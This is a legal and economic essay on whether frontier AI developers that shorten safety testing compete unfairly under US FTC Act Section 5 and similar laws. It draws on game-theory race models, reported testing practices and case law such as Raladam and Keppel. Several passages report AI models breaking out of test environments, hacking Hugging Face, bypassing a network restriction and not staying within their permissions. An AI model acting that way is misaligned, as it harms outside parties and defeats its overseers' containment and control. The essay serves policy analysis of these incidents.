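# Defining Unfair Competition Among Frontier AI Developers, Including Cutting Corners on Safety

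## What unfair competition law is and how AI safety comes into it

Unfair competition law forbids businesses from winning customers by dishonest or improper means. Standard examples include selling goods under a rival's name and spreading false claims about a competitor's products. Legislatures usually write these rules in general terms, and courts or agencies decide case by case what counts as unfair. The rules can therefore cover conduct that legislators did not foresee.

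Cutting corners on AI safety may be conduct of that kind. A frontier AI developer, a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, spends time and money checking a model for dangers before selling it. A developer that does less of this than it should can sell sooner and more cheaply than a competitor that does the work in full. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) describes intense commercial pressure on these companies and a resulting risk of a race to the bottom on safety. Corner-cutting here means skipping or shortening safety work that a stated baseline requires, in a way that saves money or time or increases sales. The baseline is the level of safety work used to judge the developer. It might come from a statute, the developer's own promise or common practice in the industry.

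### Three bodies of law

Antitrust law, which most countries outside the United States call competition law, protects the rivalry between firms that keeps prices down and quality up. Its main targets are agreements between competitors, such as price-fixing, and tactics a dominant firm uses to shut others out. Losing a sale to a rival is not enough for an antitrust case, because firms also lose sales when competition works as it should. The main American statute is the Sherman Act of 1890. Courts often apply it through a "rule of reason", which the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) describes as a test of whether a restraint of trade is economically reasonable. Government agencies bring antitrust cases, and harmed businesses or customers can also sue for damages.

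Antitrust law will rarely apply to a developer that quietly decides on its own to test less, unless it dominates its market. But it could apply to two developers that agree on a testing period, even a long one. Felstead worries that fear of antitrust scrutiny may keep companies from working together on safety.

Unfair competition law protects honest rivals and fair dealing between businesses. Courts look mainly at how a firm competed, and a small firm can break the rules as easily as a dominant one. In Germany and several other European countries, the injured competitor can sue the offender directly. In the United States, competitors can sue over particular wrongs, such as false advertising, but only the FTC can enforce the broadest provision, the ban on "unfair methods of competition" in Section 5 of the FTC Act of 1914.

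Congress did not define "unfair methods of competition." In *FTC Chair Khan on the Enforcement Policy Regarding Unfair Methods of Competition*, Khan explains that lawmakers chose not to list forbidden tactics because they knew the list would soon be out of date. In a 2022 policy statement, the FTC described unfair methods as tactics that seek an advantage while avoiding competition on the merits, and that tend to reduce competition. Competition on the merits means winning business through a better or cheaper product. Because the tactics must also tend to reduce competition, Section 5 is closer to antitrust law than a pure fairness rule would be.

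Consumer protection law protects buyers. In the United States, part of it is in the same Section 5, where Congress added a separate ban on "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in 1938. The FTC enforces that ban, state attorneys general enforce similar state statutes, and in many states customers can also sue. Whoever brings a consumer case has to show that the company misled or hurt its customers, but not that any competitor lost anything.

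### What safety work on a frontier model consists of

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) defines frontier models as highly capable general models that could have capabilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety. Examples include enabling a non-expert to design and make a biological or chemical weapon, and carrying out cyberattacks that cause catastrophic harm. Such capabilities can appear unintentionally and unexpectedly as models improve. The developer cannot identify them from the model's design, so it has to look for them.

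The search begins with tests for dangerous capabilities. Testers might, for instance, ask the model to find a usable flaw in software and record how far it gets. Anderljung and colleagues would also test whether the model stays under its operators' control. Separate tests check the safeguards, such as the training that makes a model refuse dangerous requests, by trying to persuade the model to comply or to get a request past its filters. Outside experts then examine the model independently, since a company has reasons to test its own product less strictly. The results should determine whether the model goes on sale and with what restrictions. Monitoring continues after release because users discover abilities that the testers missed and later add-ons can make an old model more capable.

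All of this takes staff, computing power and weeks of time. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (July 2026) described evaluators under pressure from both the pace of development and the soaring cost of computing, just as models' capabilities were becoming harder to measure. That month, models from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, during a safety test. Safety work therefore also includes keeping models contained while they are being tested.

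Developers set out their safety plans in safety frameworks and report what they did in system cards. A safety framework is a company's published policy on which tests and safeguards it applies at each level of model capability. Companies began publishing these policies voluntarily in September 2023, and twelve had done so by March 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models. A system card reports the tests and safeguards used for a particular model and is usually published at release.

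Comparing the two ought to show whether a developer kept its word, but a promise is a weak baseline for that comparison if the developer can clarify it on the day of release. Fortune (2026) reported a dispute between OpenAI and a watchdog group, the Midas Project, over a model called GPT-5.3-Codex. The group read OpenAI's framework as requiring extra safeguards for a model with high cyber risk. OpenAI answered that the requirement applied only to models that combined high cyber risk with the ability to operate independently for long periods, which it believed this model lacked. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and pointed to a clarification in the report it had released with the model.

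### The eight-week case

A hypothetical case helps to compare legal rules. A frontier developer has published a plan to test every major new model for eight weeks before release, a period it chose itself and that no statute sets. The testing includes tests for dangerous capabilities, attempts to defeat the safeguards and a review by outside experts. A rival has a model of similar ability and starts testing on the same day. A large customer, such as an insurer that wants one model for its whole workforce, is ready to sign with whichever company delivers first.

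The developer stops testing after one week, releases its model and wins the contract. The rival tests for the full eight weeks and releases its model after the customer has signed with the developer. No accident has happened so far, and nobody has shown that the developer's model is dangerous.

The example leaves open what the developer told the customer about its testing and why it thought one week was enough, because legal rules differ in how much weight they give these facts.

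The numbers are invented but plausible. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*, citing the Financial Times, reports that OpenAI allowed six months for tests of GPT-4 in 2023 but gave evaluators days, sometimes less than a week, for later models.

### Efficiency or shifted risk

The developer in the eight-week case was faster, which the law ordinarily allows. Competition is meant to benefit customers by shifting business from slower companies to those that find ways to deliver sooner or at lower cost.

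If the developer automated its tests and ran them in parallel on more computers, so that one week covers everything that used to take eight, the seven weeks saved are a real efficiency and the rival has lost to a better-run company. But suppose the developer instead skipped the outside review and most of the tests for dangerous capabilities. Any problems those tests would have found are still there. The developer keeps the contract, while the risk passes to the insurer, its policyholders and strangers who never dealt with either company. Economists call a cost that falls on outsiders a negative externality.

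From the outside, these two developers look the same, because they launch on the same day at the same price and neither has had an accident. In most real cases, a developer would probably automate some tests and drop others. Penalising every shortened test would punish the efficient developer as well as the careless one, and would give both a reason to publish vaguer plans next time. But a rule that applied only after an accident would come too late to help the rival, and perhaps too late to protect other people.

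Any workable rule therefore has to answer four questions.

1. Which conduct does it cover? Stopping the tests early is one candidate. A developer might also drop the outside review, or run every test and ignore a bad result. The drafter must decide too whether an honest misjudgement counts, or only a deliberate choice to save time.

2. Against which baseline? The developer in the eight-week case fell short of its own plan. Had it promised only one week, the same testing would have kept the promise, with the same risk to everyone else. Common practice avoids that oddity but creates another, since the baseline sinks if every developer cuts its testing together.

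3. With what effect on competition? One rival lost one contract. Under some laws that is enough, while others require harm to the market as a whole. Someone must also establish that the seven weeks decided the sale, and that the insurer did not simply prefer the product or the price.

4. On what proof? The test logs and the internal messages about the launch date are in the developer's hands. Without an accident to point to, a claimant has to show from those records that the missing work mattered.

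### Where the law stood in December 2026

As of December 2026, no regulator appears to have defined reduced AI safety testing as unfair competition. The nearest government action is a lawsuit that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, filed against OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the Hugging Face attack. He sued under the state's Unfair Competition Law, but the case centres on an injury other than harm to competitors. As IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* explains, the statute covers unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices generally, not only dealings between competitors.

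The introduction to California Attorney General Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* already contains much of what a corner-cutting claim would need. Bonta alleges that OpenAI put growth and rapid development before safety and broke its own internal policies, which would provide a baseline for judging its conduct. He objects that governments, businesses and the public should not have to bear the cost of protecting themselves from unsafe experiments, which amounts to a complaint that OpenAI shifted risk onto them. He also wants the company to give up profits it made through the alleged misconduct.

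The introduction does not claim that a competitor lost business. The Los Angeles Times, in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), called Hugging Face a rival of OpenAI, but the harm to Hugging Face was a break-in. The conduct also differs from the eight-week case, because Bonta mainly complains that OpenAI contained and monitored its models badly while testing them. An OpenAI spokesman told the Associated Press that the suit appears to single out the company over a challenge every major AI lab has identified (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). That response would carry some weight if OpenAI's conduct were judged against common practice, but much less if it were judged against the company's own policies. No court had ruled on the claims when the first reports of the suit appeared.

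Other public actions rest on consumer protection. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) comes closest to the language of competition on the merits. It alleges that OpenAI's success "has not been earned" and that the harms to users follow from a quest to win the "AI arms race". But it was brought under Florida's ban on deceptive and unfair trade practices, and the victims it describes are users and the public. Eight more states sued OpenAI in October 2026 under their consumer protection laws, according to TheWrap's *OpenAI Sued by 8 States Over ChatGPT Safety Concerns*. The FTC's inquiry into AI developers concerns unfair and deceptive practices, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over potential consumer harms*. *In re OpenAI* (2024), an earlier request to the FTC from the advocacy group Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), also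 concerned such practices and asked the agency to require ongoing testing and risk monitoring at OpenAI.

The facts of one private suit are closer to the eight-week case than any of these. The parents of Adam Raine, a sixteen-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT, allege that OpenAI shortened its safety testing, in breach of its own protocols, to release GPT-4o early. In the *First Amended Complaint*, filed by their lawyers, Edelson PC, they say that investors pushed for the faster launch to meet financial or competitive objectives, and they include a violation of California's Unfair Competition Law among their claims. These remain allegations, and the parents are suing over the death of a user. No developer is yet known to have sued another for testing too little.

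## How doing less safety work can win business, and what developers have done

A developer that spends eight weeks testing a model pays for the work and gives every rival eight weeks in which to launch first. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), which Askell, Brundage and Hadfield wrote while working at OpenAI, argues that safety work is especially costly when launching first is valuable, because the company loses business as well as paying wages. The paper also counts costs unrelated to time. A safer product may perform worse, as a self-driving car does under a speed limit, and a company may decide not to build a profitable product at all.

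A company that launches first can win customers who build their work around its product and then find it expensive to switch. It can also secure hardware, data and researchers before they become scarce. But latecomers can build on the leader's research and see what customers want before committing. Askell and colleagues cite research suggesting that latecomers often do better. They present their argument as an analysis of pessimistic scenarios in which going first brings at least a moderate advantage.

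Technical leads in AI tend to be short. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) notes that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine to two percent in thirteen months, and argues that a country gains nothing by giving up safety for so brief a lead. A company might still benefit from a short lead. In the eight-week case, the developer needs to be ahead only when the insurer signs, and it may keep the contract long after the rival's model overtakes its own.

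Suppose one company tests less to launch sooner. Its rivals now expect to finish further behind, so they have a reason to test less too. Once they all do, each is roughly where it started in the race, but every product is more dangerous. Economists call this a collective action problem because all the companies would be better off if none of them cut testing, yet each expects to gain by cutting it. A price war has the same structure, but the law generally welcomes it because customers pay less. When companies race to cut testing, people outside the race suffer part of the harm.

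Drug companies also profit from reaching the market early, yet they do not generally race to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues think the most plausible explanation is that regulators, courts and customers make an unsafe drug costly to the company that sells it. These pressures are weaker in AI. Few customers can judge how safe a model is, and the developer may not know either. Much of the harm may fall on people who never bought the product. A very large accident could also cost more than the company owns, so its managers have little financial reason to worry about losses beyond that point.

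### Two developers and one contract

Suppose a developer and its rival compete for a contract worth 100 million dollars. Testing costs 5 million. A developer that skips testing saves that money but pays, on average, 10 million in liability for accidents. If both test or both skip testing, each has an even chance of winning. If only one skips, it launches first and wins with probability 0.8. These figures are illustrative. The table gives expected profits in millions, with the developer's first and the rival's second.

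| | Rival tests | Rival skips |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer tests** | 45, 45 | 15, 70 |
| **Developer skips** | 70, 15 | 40, 40 |

If both developers test, each expects half of 100, minus 5, or 45. If only one tests, it expects 20 minus 5, or 15, while the one that skips testing expects 80 minus 10, or 70. If both skip testing, each expects 50 minus 10, or 40.

A developer gets 25 million more by skipping the tests, whatever its rival does. It gets 70 million rather than 45 million if the rival tests, and 40 million rather than 15 million if the rival skips. So both skip, and each ends up 5 million worse off than if both had tested. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. The table leaves out harm the developer will never have to pay for, such as losses that policyholders cannot trace to the model.

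Askell and colleagues list five conditions that make cooperation more likely. One is confidence that the other side will cooperate, but that does not help in this example, because a developer that is certain its rival will test still gains 25 million by skipping. The other four concern payoffs. Companies are more likely to cooperate if they gain more when they all cooperate, lose less when a rival does not, gain less by not cooperating themselves, or lose more when nobody cooperates.

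Liability could remove the gain from skipping testing if it raised the amount a developer expected to pay for accidents from 10 million to more than 35 million. The customer, an insurer, could also remove the gain if it cared enough about testing to lower the early developer's chance of winning from 0.8 to below 0.55.

A fine would have to be large, because investigators may never find out what happened. If they catch one offender in ten, the fine must exceed 250 million, two and a half times the value of the contract, to outweigh a gain of 25 million. If they catch half, anything above 50 million is enough. Taking back the revenue from the contract would be a much weaker deterrent. A developer that skips testing while its rival tests expects revenue of 80 million, so a one-in-ten risk of losing it costs only 8 million on average. Repayment alone would deter that developer only if investigators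 caught more than about 31 percent of offenders.

Better testing tools would also change the result. If a developer automates its tests, completes all of them in a week for the same 5 million, and wins with probability 0.8, it can expect 75 million, more than the developer that skipped tests.

The example covers a single contract, whereas real developers compete repeatedly. Askell and colleagues point out that repeated dealings usually make cooperation easier, since a company that stops cooperating can expect its rivals to respond. But rivals can respond only if they notice, and they may be unable to tell whether a company is doing what it agreed to do. A company may also invest too little in safety without realising it.

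### Races among many developers

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a longer race, with many rounds, a small payment in each round and a large prize for finishing first. Safe developers pay for precautions and move at normal speed. Unsafe developers save that cost and move faster, but they risk a disaster that wipes out everything they have earned. They also earn nothing in any round in which someone discovers their unsafe work. A third type starts out safe and then copies its opponent's last choice. In the simulations, 100 players race in pairs and tend to imitate those who earn more, so profitable behaviour spreads.

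The result depends on how large the final prize is compared with the payments along the way. When the prize is close and outweighs everything else, the most important figures are *s*, the speed of an unsafe developer relative to a safe one, and *p*, the probability of disaster for a developer that never takes precautions.

If both developers in a pair are unsafe, they reach the prize *s* times as fast but keep it only with probability 1 − *p*. The pair is better off being safe when *s*(1 − *p*) is less than 1, which means *p* > 1 − 1/*s*.

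The calculation is different for an individual developer, because an unsafe developer wins the whole prize, instead of half, when it races a safe one. Over two races, one against each type of opponent, an unsafe developer wins one and a half prizes, three times the half prize that a safe developer wins. After accounting for speed (*s*) and the probability of disaster (*p*), safe conduct spreads only when 3*s*(1 − *p*) is less than 1, or *p* > 1 − 1/(3*s*).

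If unsafe developers are 1.5 times as fast, these limits are 33 and 78 percent. When the chance of disaster is below 33 percent, unsafe development pays better for the pair as well as for each developer. Above 78 percent, disaster is so likely that developers choose safety without regulation. Between those limits, two developers would earn more if both were safe, but unsafe development takes over. Han and colleagues see a need for regulation only in this middle range.

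The speed advantage in the eight-week case would be smaller if the developer and its rival each spent 40 weeks building a model before testing began. The developer would finish in 41 weeks and the rival in 48, so *s* would be about 1.17, and the middle range would run from about 15 to 72 percent. Because the faster developer takes the whole prize, even a small gain in speed leaves a wide range of risks in which developers cut corners and both end up worse off.

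Cutting corners is less profitable when the prize is far off, because developers then depend mainly on the payments from each round and lose some of that income if they are caught. Developers that act safely or copy their opponents do well under these conditions. If disaster is unlikely, developers can be too cautious, and Han and colleagues find that less monitoring would then leave them better off overall.

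More competitors make the problem worse, since a single unsafe developer is enough to win the race. Detection has little effect when the prize is close, because a developer that is caught loses the payment for that round, or in one version for all later rounds too, but can still win the prize. A legal order would have the same weakness if it cost the developer some money but let it keep the customer.

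The 33 percent limit reflects only what the developers earn. Including harm to the public would lower it, so it should not be read as an acceptable level of risk. The model's players also have to take every precaution or none, unless they are copying an opponent, whereas a real company is more likely to shorten some tests and keep others. Han and colleagues built a model because they had little data on the actual race, so their results explain how the pressure could work but don't measure how strong it is in the real industry.

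Experts regard competition between AI developers or states as a serious risk. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts to assess 24 risks over five years. The experts gave competition an average severity of 3.49 out of 5, tied with dangerous capabilities for the highest score. On average, they put its chance of causing a catastrophe, such as more than a million deaths, at 16.6 percent. Saeri and colleagues stress that these figures are averages of personal judgments. The experts also seem to think practical countermeasures would help, because competition was not among the five risks whose chance of catastrophe stayed above 10 percent when they assumed such measures.

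### Shorter testing

The best-documented example is GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024. According to a Washington Post article republished in the Sun Journal, OpenAI's staff ran the tests for catastrophic risks in a single week to meet a launch date its leaders had chosen. Three people familiar with the work said some members of the safety team felt pressure to hurry. One of them complained that OpenAI had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe to release.

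OpenAI replied that it "didn't cut corners", although the launch had been stressful. A member of the team that ran the tests said that a week was enough to complete them, but admitted that the schedule had been "squeezed". He said the team had rehearsed before the model was ready and booked evaluators in different cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. He also said company leaders had agreed to release an earlier version, which the team had already tested, if the results were alarming. But the team had to warn the internal advisers who review such results that they would have little time to do so.

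The single week covered only the evaluations under OpenAI's safety framework, which were one part of the testing. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card*, more than 100 outside testers examined successive versions of the model between early March and late June 2024, starting about two months before the launch and continuing for more than a month after it. A claimant who relied on the total number of weeks of testing could therefore lose to a developer that had shortened the most important tests and kept the rest.

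Several lawsuits make stronger claims about the same events. Adam Raine's parents say that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, brought the launch forward to compete with Google, and that this "made proper safety testing impossible" (Los Angeles Times, 2025). According to PPC Land, they allege that Altman chose 13 May 2024, the day before Google launched a competing Gemini model, and that months of planned evaluation shrank to seven days. The Tech Justice Law Project, which publicised a group of similar suits, also says that OpenAI wanted to beat Gemini to market.

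The same allegation appears in newer cases. Tech Justice Law Project's *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) alleges that Altman personally overruled his safety team because he feared that OpenAI was falling behind. Its *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) contains almost the same passage. The two complaints add limited new evidence, since both quote the remark about the launch party that the Washington Post had published two years earlier.

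Even if the plaintiffs prove their allegations, they will not have shown that Google lost a customer. It is also unclear whether longer testing would have stopped the launch, because the employees who complained about the schedule expected the model to pass.

The Financial Times based its April 2025 story about OpenAI's shorter safety tests on accounts from eight people familiar with the matter, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), an Investing.com summary. City AM reported that one current tester called the approach "reckless" and that OpenAI was trying to stay ahead of Google, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI.

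Besides the shorter schedule, there were complaints about which models OpenAI tested. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* explains that OpenAI had committed to specialised tests for misuse, such as developing biological weapons. These tests involve fine-tuning a model, or training it further on specially prepared data, to see how dangerous it could become. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had done this only with older and less capable models. Testers also examined checkpoints, which are intermediate versions of models still in development.

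OpenAI answered that automation had made its testing more efficient and that the checkpoints were almost identical to the final models. Johannes Heidecke, who leads its safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. Automation could well explain a shorter schedule, but not why OpenAI would leave out a test it had promised. On that point, the company said that there was no standard requirement for fine-tuning, and that it followed best practice and documented what it did. That defence appeals to common practice and does not address OpenAI's own commitment.

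### Releasing first and reporting later

A developer can also launch a model and publish the system card afterwards. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published a system card, which it calls a model card, in April. It told the news site TechCrunch that the first version was experimental and had already been safety tested. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 and published a model card in August. Between those dates, an xAI adviser said the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities, but outsiders could not check the results.

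A late report does not prove that the testing was late or incomplete, because the developer may have run every test and put off writing up the results. But a customer that signs in the first few weeks has to buy without seeing those results, and a competitor that waits for its own report before releasing its model may lose that customer even if both developers ran the same tests. Where a statute requires the report, publishing it late may also break the law.

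### Promises that depend on rivals

Askell and colleagues quote OpenAI's 2018 commitment to stop competing with a safety-conscious project, and start helping it, if that project came close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI did. In the April 2025 version of its safety framework, by contrast, OpenAI reserved the right to loosen its own requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The conditions were that OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had really changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment and assess whether it would meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm.

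Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, changed its safety framework in February 2026. It had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that month that Anthropic would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over a competitor. The company built the new version around safety roadmaps and risk reports.

The two-developer example provides a serious argument for such clauses. A company that tests while its rival skips testing expects only 15 million, and the customer still buys the less tested model four times out of five. Restraint by one company is then expensive and protects few people. OpenAI's clause takes effect after another developer has released a dangerous system. Anthropic's, however, depends on how close the competition is, and Askell and colleagues expect the pressure to cut corners to be strongest when competition is close.

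Developers with clauses like these resemble the players in Han and colleagues' model who start out safe and then copy their opponents. Such players help keep a race safe when the prize is distant, but they do not change the outcome when it is close. The clauses would also affect a later legal claim, because a developer that loosens its safeguards as its published policy allows has not broken its promise. A claimant would need some other baseline for judging the developer's conduct.

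### Claims that go beyond the tests

A developer may do little testing and still advertise its product as safe. Florida's attorney general accuses OpenAI of something similar. The complaint cites posts telling parents that ChatGPT is safe for teenagers, and advertisements that present it as dependable help in running a 2,000-acre farm. The attorney general says the advertisements do not mention that ChatGPT can be wrong.

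Accurate test results can also mislead. Adam Raine's parents cite the system card for GPT-5, a later OpenAI model, as evidence of how the company had tested GPT-4o. Tech Policy Press quotes their argument that OpenAI relied almost entirely on single, isolated prompts, although it had designed the product for long conversations, and so created "the illusion of perfect safety scores". These are allegations, but the same problem could arise with any benchmark (a standard set of tasks on which developers compare their models). A company can report a true score from tests run under much easier conditions than its customers will face.

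Such claims hurt careful competitors by removing the reward for testing. In the two-developer example, skipping tests was no longer worthwhile once the insurer's preference for a tested product brought the early developer's chance of winning below 0.55. An insurer that believes both developers have done the same tests has no reason to prefer either for its testing. The developer that skipped them then keeps its head start and also gets credit for safety.

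### Unfair conduct unrelated to safety

AI developers can compete unfairly in ways that have little to do with safety. A developer can copy a rival's model by asking it a very large number of questions and training a new model on the answers, which is called distillation and avoids much of the cost of the original research. A developer can also steal trade secrets, for instance by hiring an engineer who brings confidential files along. A powerful developer might also sign exclusive deals with customers or suppliers of computing power, so that competitors cannot reach them even with a better product.

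In these cases the rival's loss is fairly easy to identify, because someone has used its work without permission, taken its secrets or closed off its route to customers. The developer in the eight-week case did none of these things, so a court can call its conduct unfair only by comparing its testing with a baseline.

The categories can overlap. A developer that copies a rival's model might reproduce its abilities without its safeguards, saving on both research and safety work. A lawyer for the rival would probably make the copying claim first, because it does not require deciding how much testing is enough.

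### Evidence against a simple race to the bottom

Askell and colleagues assume for much of their argument that companies care only about profit, though they do not find this plausible. Employees and managers often care about how their products affect people, and this concern nearly always favours more safety work. Askell and colleagues also warn that describing companies as interested only in profit may encourage them to behave that way.

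OpenAI has both shortened and added to its safety work. In June 2025, two months after the Financial Times story, Fortune (2025) reported that the company was increasing its safety testing because it expected its next models to raise the risk of biological weapons. Both reports can be true, because a company can add new tests while giving its staff less time for each model. But together they are evidence against the idea that competition steadily reduces all safety spending.

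Stronger evidence comes from 2026, after AI models broke out of the environments in which companies were testing them. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that OpenAI's staff did not realise their models had broken out a second time until Hugging Face disclosed in July that unknown AI models had hacked it. Anthropic said that three cases of its own models hacking outside companies all involved the same configuration error by Irregular, a firm involved in the testing. Irregular said it had resolved the problem and was developing new standards for testing models safely. Such an error is a safety failure, but it does not necessarily show that a company cut corners.

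Both developers then slowed some of their work. Axios reported in August that OpenAI had paused part of its latest models' training for two weeks. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI said it had also delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic stopped outside cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, as it explained in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026).

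OpenAI announced a broader pause in late September, covering other training, evaluation and tool use by its most capable models. The Press Trust of India traced the decision to an agent that had bypassed a network restriction during training, while the Associated Press linked it to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, then reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its permissions.

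A company interested only in launching first would not have shelved a model so close to release. But the pauses followed serious incidents, several of them public. In the two-developer example, a visible accident would raise the developer's estimate of its expected liability, perhaps from 10 million to more than 35 million, which would make testing the profitable choice even for a selfish company. The pauses are therefore good evidence that developers respond to dangers they have seen, but weaker evidence about whether a developer will look for dangers nobody has noticed yet, as in the eight-week case.

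Safety work may also lose a developer less business than the simple example assumes. Abiri argues that clear rules can speed up development by reducing uncertainty, and he cites companies that say good governance has streamlined their work. If careful testing uncovers a fault before launch, the developer doesn't have to repair a product that thousands of people already use.

Some customers may be willing to pay for that care. Askell and colleagues note that buyers who want safe products, and can recognise them, will pay less for unsafe ones or refuse them. The insurer in the eight-week case has a strong reason to do so, because it will have to answer to its policyholders for the model's mistakes. A buyer that large could ask for the test results before signing, or make eight weeks of testing a condition of the contract. Smaller customers usually have to rely on what the developer tells them.

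## The American ban on unfair methods of competition

The FTC Act bans unfair methods of competition in a single sentence. In the current wording, as Khan quotes it, "unfair methods of competition in or affecting commerce" are "hereby declared unlawful". The next clause directs the FTC to prevent businesses from using them.

The FTC can issue a complaint when it has reason to believe that a company is competing unfairly and that a case would serve the public interest. After a hearing, it can order the company to stop. *Section 5 of the FTC Act* (2026), by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, explains that Congress left the ban out of its definition of the "antitrust laws", so private plaintiffs cannot use it to claim triple damages.

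An order to stop is a mild remedy against a developer that has already won its customer. In the two-developer example, the developer that skipped the tests would keep the contract and the extra 25 million dollars it gained by skipping them. It would risk civil penalties only if it later disobeyed the order.

### Why Congress left the phrase open

The first version of the 1914 bill banned "unfair competition". Courts had already given that term a settled and fairly narrow meaning, so Congress changed it to "unfair methods of competition" to give the new agency broader authority.

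The U.S. Supreme Court's *Federal Trade Commission v. R. F. Keppel & Bro., Inc* (1934) recounts this history. A Senate committee got its concern about an outdated list from a manufacturers' representative, who pointed out that people could invent more practices after Congress wrote twenty into the law. House negotiators added that the same practice may do harm in some circumstances and good in others. Senator Newlands, who introduced the bill, spoke of practices "against good morals in trade" and cited Germany, which left it to its courts to decide which practices these were.

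A developer therefore could not defend itself by arguing that model testing was unknown in 1914. But the history does little to show which new practices are unfair. The Court expected the answer to emerge from a "gradual process of judicial inclusion and exclusion", so the decided cases are a better guide than the statute's text.

### A slimming product sold as safe

The Raladam Company sold Marmola, an "obesity cure" that contained dried thyroid, and advertised it as safe. The FTC found that most people could not take it safely without a doctor's supervision. In 1929 the FTC ordered the company to stop recommending Marmola for obesity without a warning.

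In *Federal Trade Commission v. Raladam Co* (1931), the U.S. Supreme Court accepted that Raladam's product was dangerous but ruled against the FTC because it had not shown that the company's advertisements hurt any competitor. The Court held that the FTC must establish that the method is unfair, that it is a method of competition, and that a case would serve the public interest.

No rival had testified about lost sales. The evidence that rivals existed came mainly from a list in the American Medical Association's files and a witness who had bought five other treatments in Chicago drugstores. The doctors who had warned about Marmola did not count as competitors, because they practised a profession and did not sell remedies. The Court wrote that "unfair trade methods are not per se unfair methods of competition."

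According to the FTC's own short history of the case, luring buyers with false claims had seemed plainly unfair to competitors who followed the rules. The agency could satisfy the Court by showing that substantial competition existed, or could exist, and that the advertisements had injured it or clearly threatened to. It did not have to name a particular victim.

The FTC tried again with better evidence. It found that Raladam's claims led buyers to choose Marmola over competing products, and in 1942 the U.S. Supreme Court held that these findings were enough to support an order. When a company misleads buyers about a product in active competition with others, the FTC may infer that honest competitors will lose trade, without having to trace a specific lost sale.

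The FTC lost in 1931 because it had not proved harm to competitors. That harm would be easy to prove in the eight-week case, where a known rival lost a known contract. But both Raladam decisions concerned false claims about safety, so neither settles whether a company competes unfairly if it sells an inadequately tested product without making false claims about it.

In an aside in the 1931 opinion, the Court also found it hard to see why Congress would protect "the business of one knave from the unfair competition of another". It left the question open, and a developer accused of shortening its tests would probably raise it if all its rivals had done the same.

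### Candy that careful manufacturers refused to sell

Keppel, decided in 1934, is closer to the problem of developers competing by cutting corners on safety. The company sold penny candy in "break and take" packages, in which luck decided what a child got for the money. In one assortment, four of the 120 pieces had a cent hidden in the wrapper. The candy was smaller or worse than ordinary candy at a comparable price, but children preferred the gamble.

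Manufacturers of ordinary candy lost trade as a result. Many refused to sell the new packages because they thought it wrong to encourage children to gamble, while others reluctantly began selling them. By the time of the case, at least forty manufacturers were using the method.

Keppel argued that competitors could protect themselves by selling the same packages, and an appeals court agreed. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed that decision, saying it was unfair to make competitors choose between losing business and adopting a practice that they were under "a powerful moral compulsion not to adopt". Twelve years earlier, the Court had similarly ruled against a company that labelled partly cotton underwear "natural wool", even though honest manufacturers could have protected their sales by printing false labels too.

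The candy makers faced the same collective action problem as developers that shorten tests because their rivals do. Keppel therefore gives the FTC a way to call corner-cutting unfair without proving that anyone lied. It also answers a developer's defence that its rivals were free to test less too.

The Court had other reasons besides this dilemma. The buyers were children who could not protect themselves, courts and legislatures had long treated lotteries as contrary to public policy, and a large share of the industry considered the practice unscrupulous. The Court added that the FTC had no power to regulate merely for the sake of "censoring the morals of business men" or sparing merchants troublesome competition.

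These reasons fit AI testing less well. The insurer can ask for test results, but its policyholders cannot. Judges have no long tradition of condemning shortened tests. Safety frameworks suggest that developers see testing as part of responsible business, but OpenAI's framework has an exception for when a rival is less careful. A claimant would need better evidence that the industry considers the shortened tests wrong.

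### Where courts stopped the FTC

The U.S. Supreme Court gave the broadest description of the FTC's power in a 1972 case about Sperry & Hutchinson, which supplied trading stamps that shoppers collected and exchanged for goods. The company tried to stop other businesses from trading in the stamps, and the FTC ordered it to end this. The Court did not uphold the order, but it held that the FTC could act against unfair competitive practices that violated neither the letter nor the spirit of the antitrust laws, and could protect consumers as well as competitors.

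But the FTC had based its order on harm to competition and then defended it in the Supreme Court on other grounds. The Court refused to uphold the order for reasons the agency had not given when issuing it. The parties later settled, so no court decided whether the stamp company's conduct was unfair in the wider sense.

Appeals courts then rejected three attempts to use the ban beyond ordinary antitrust law, the first two in 1980. One 1980 case concerned a publisher of airline timetables that did not run an airline itself but whose listings disadvantaged commuter airlines. The other concerned the way timber companies calculated freight charges, and the court wanted proof that the practice had actually affected competition.

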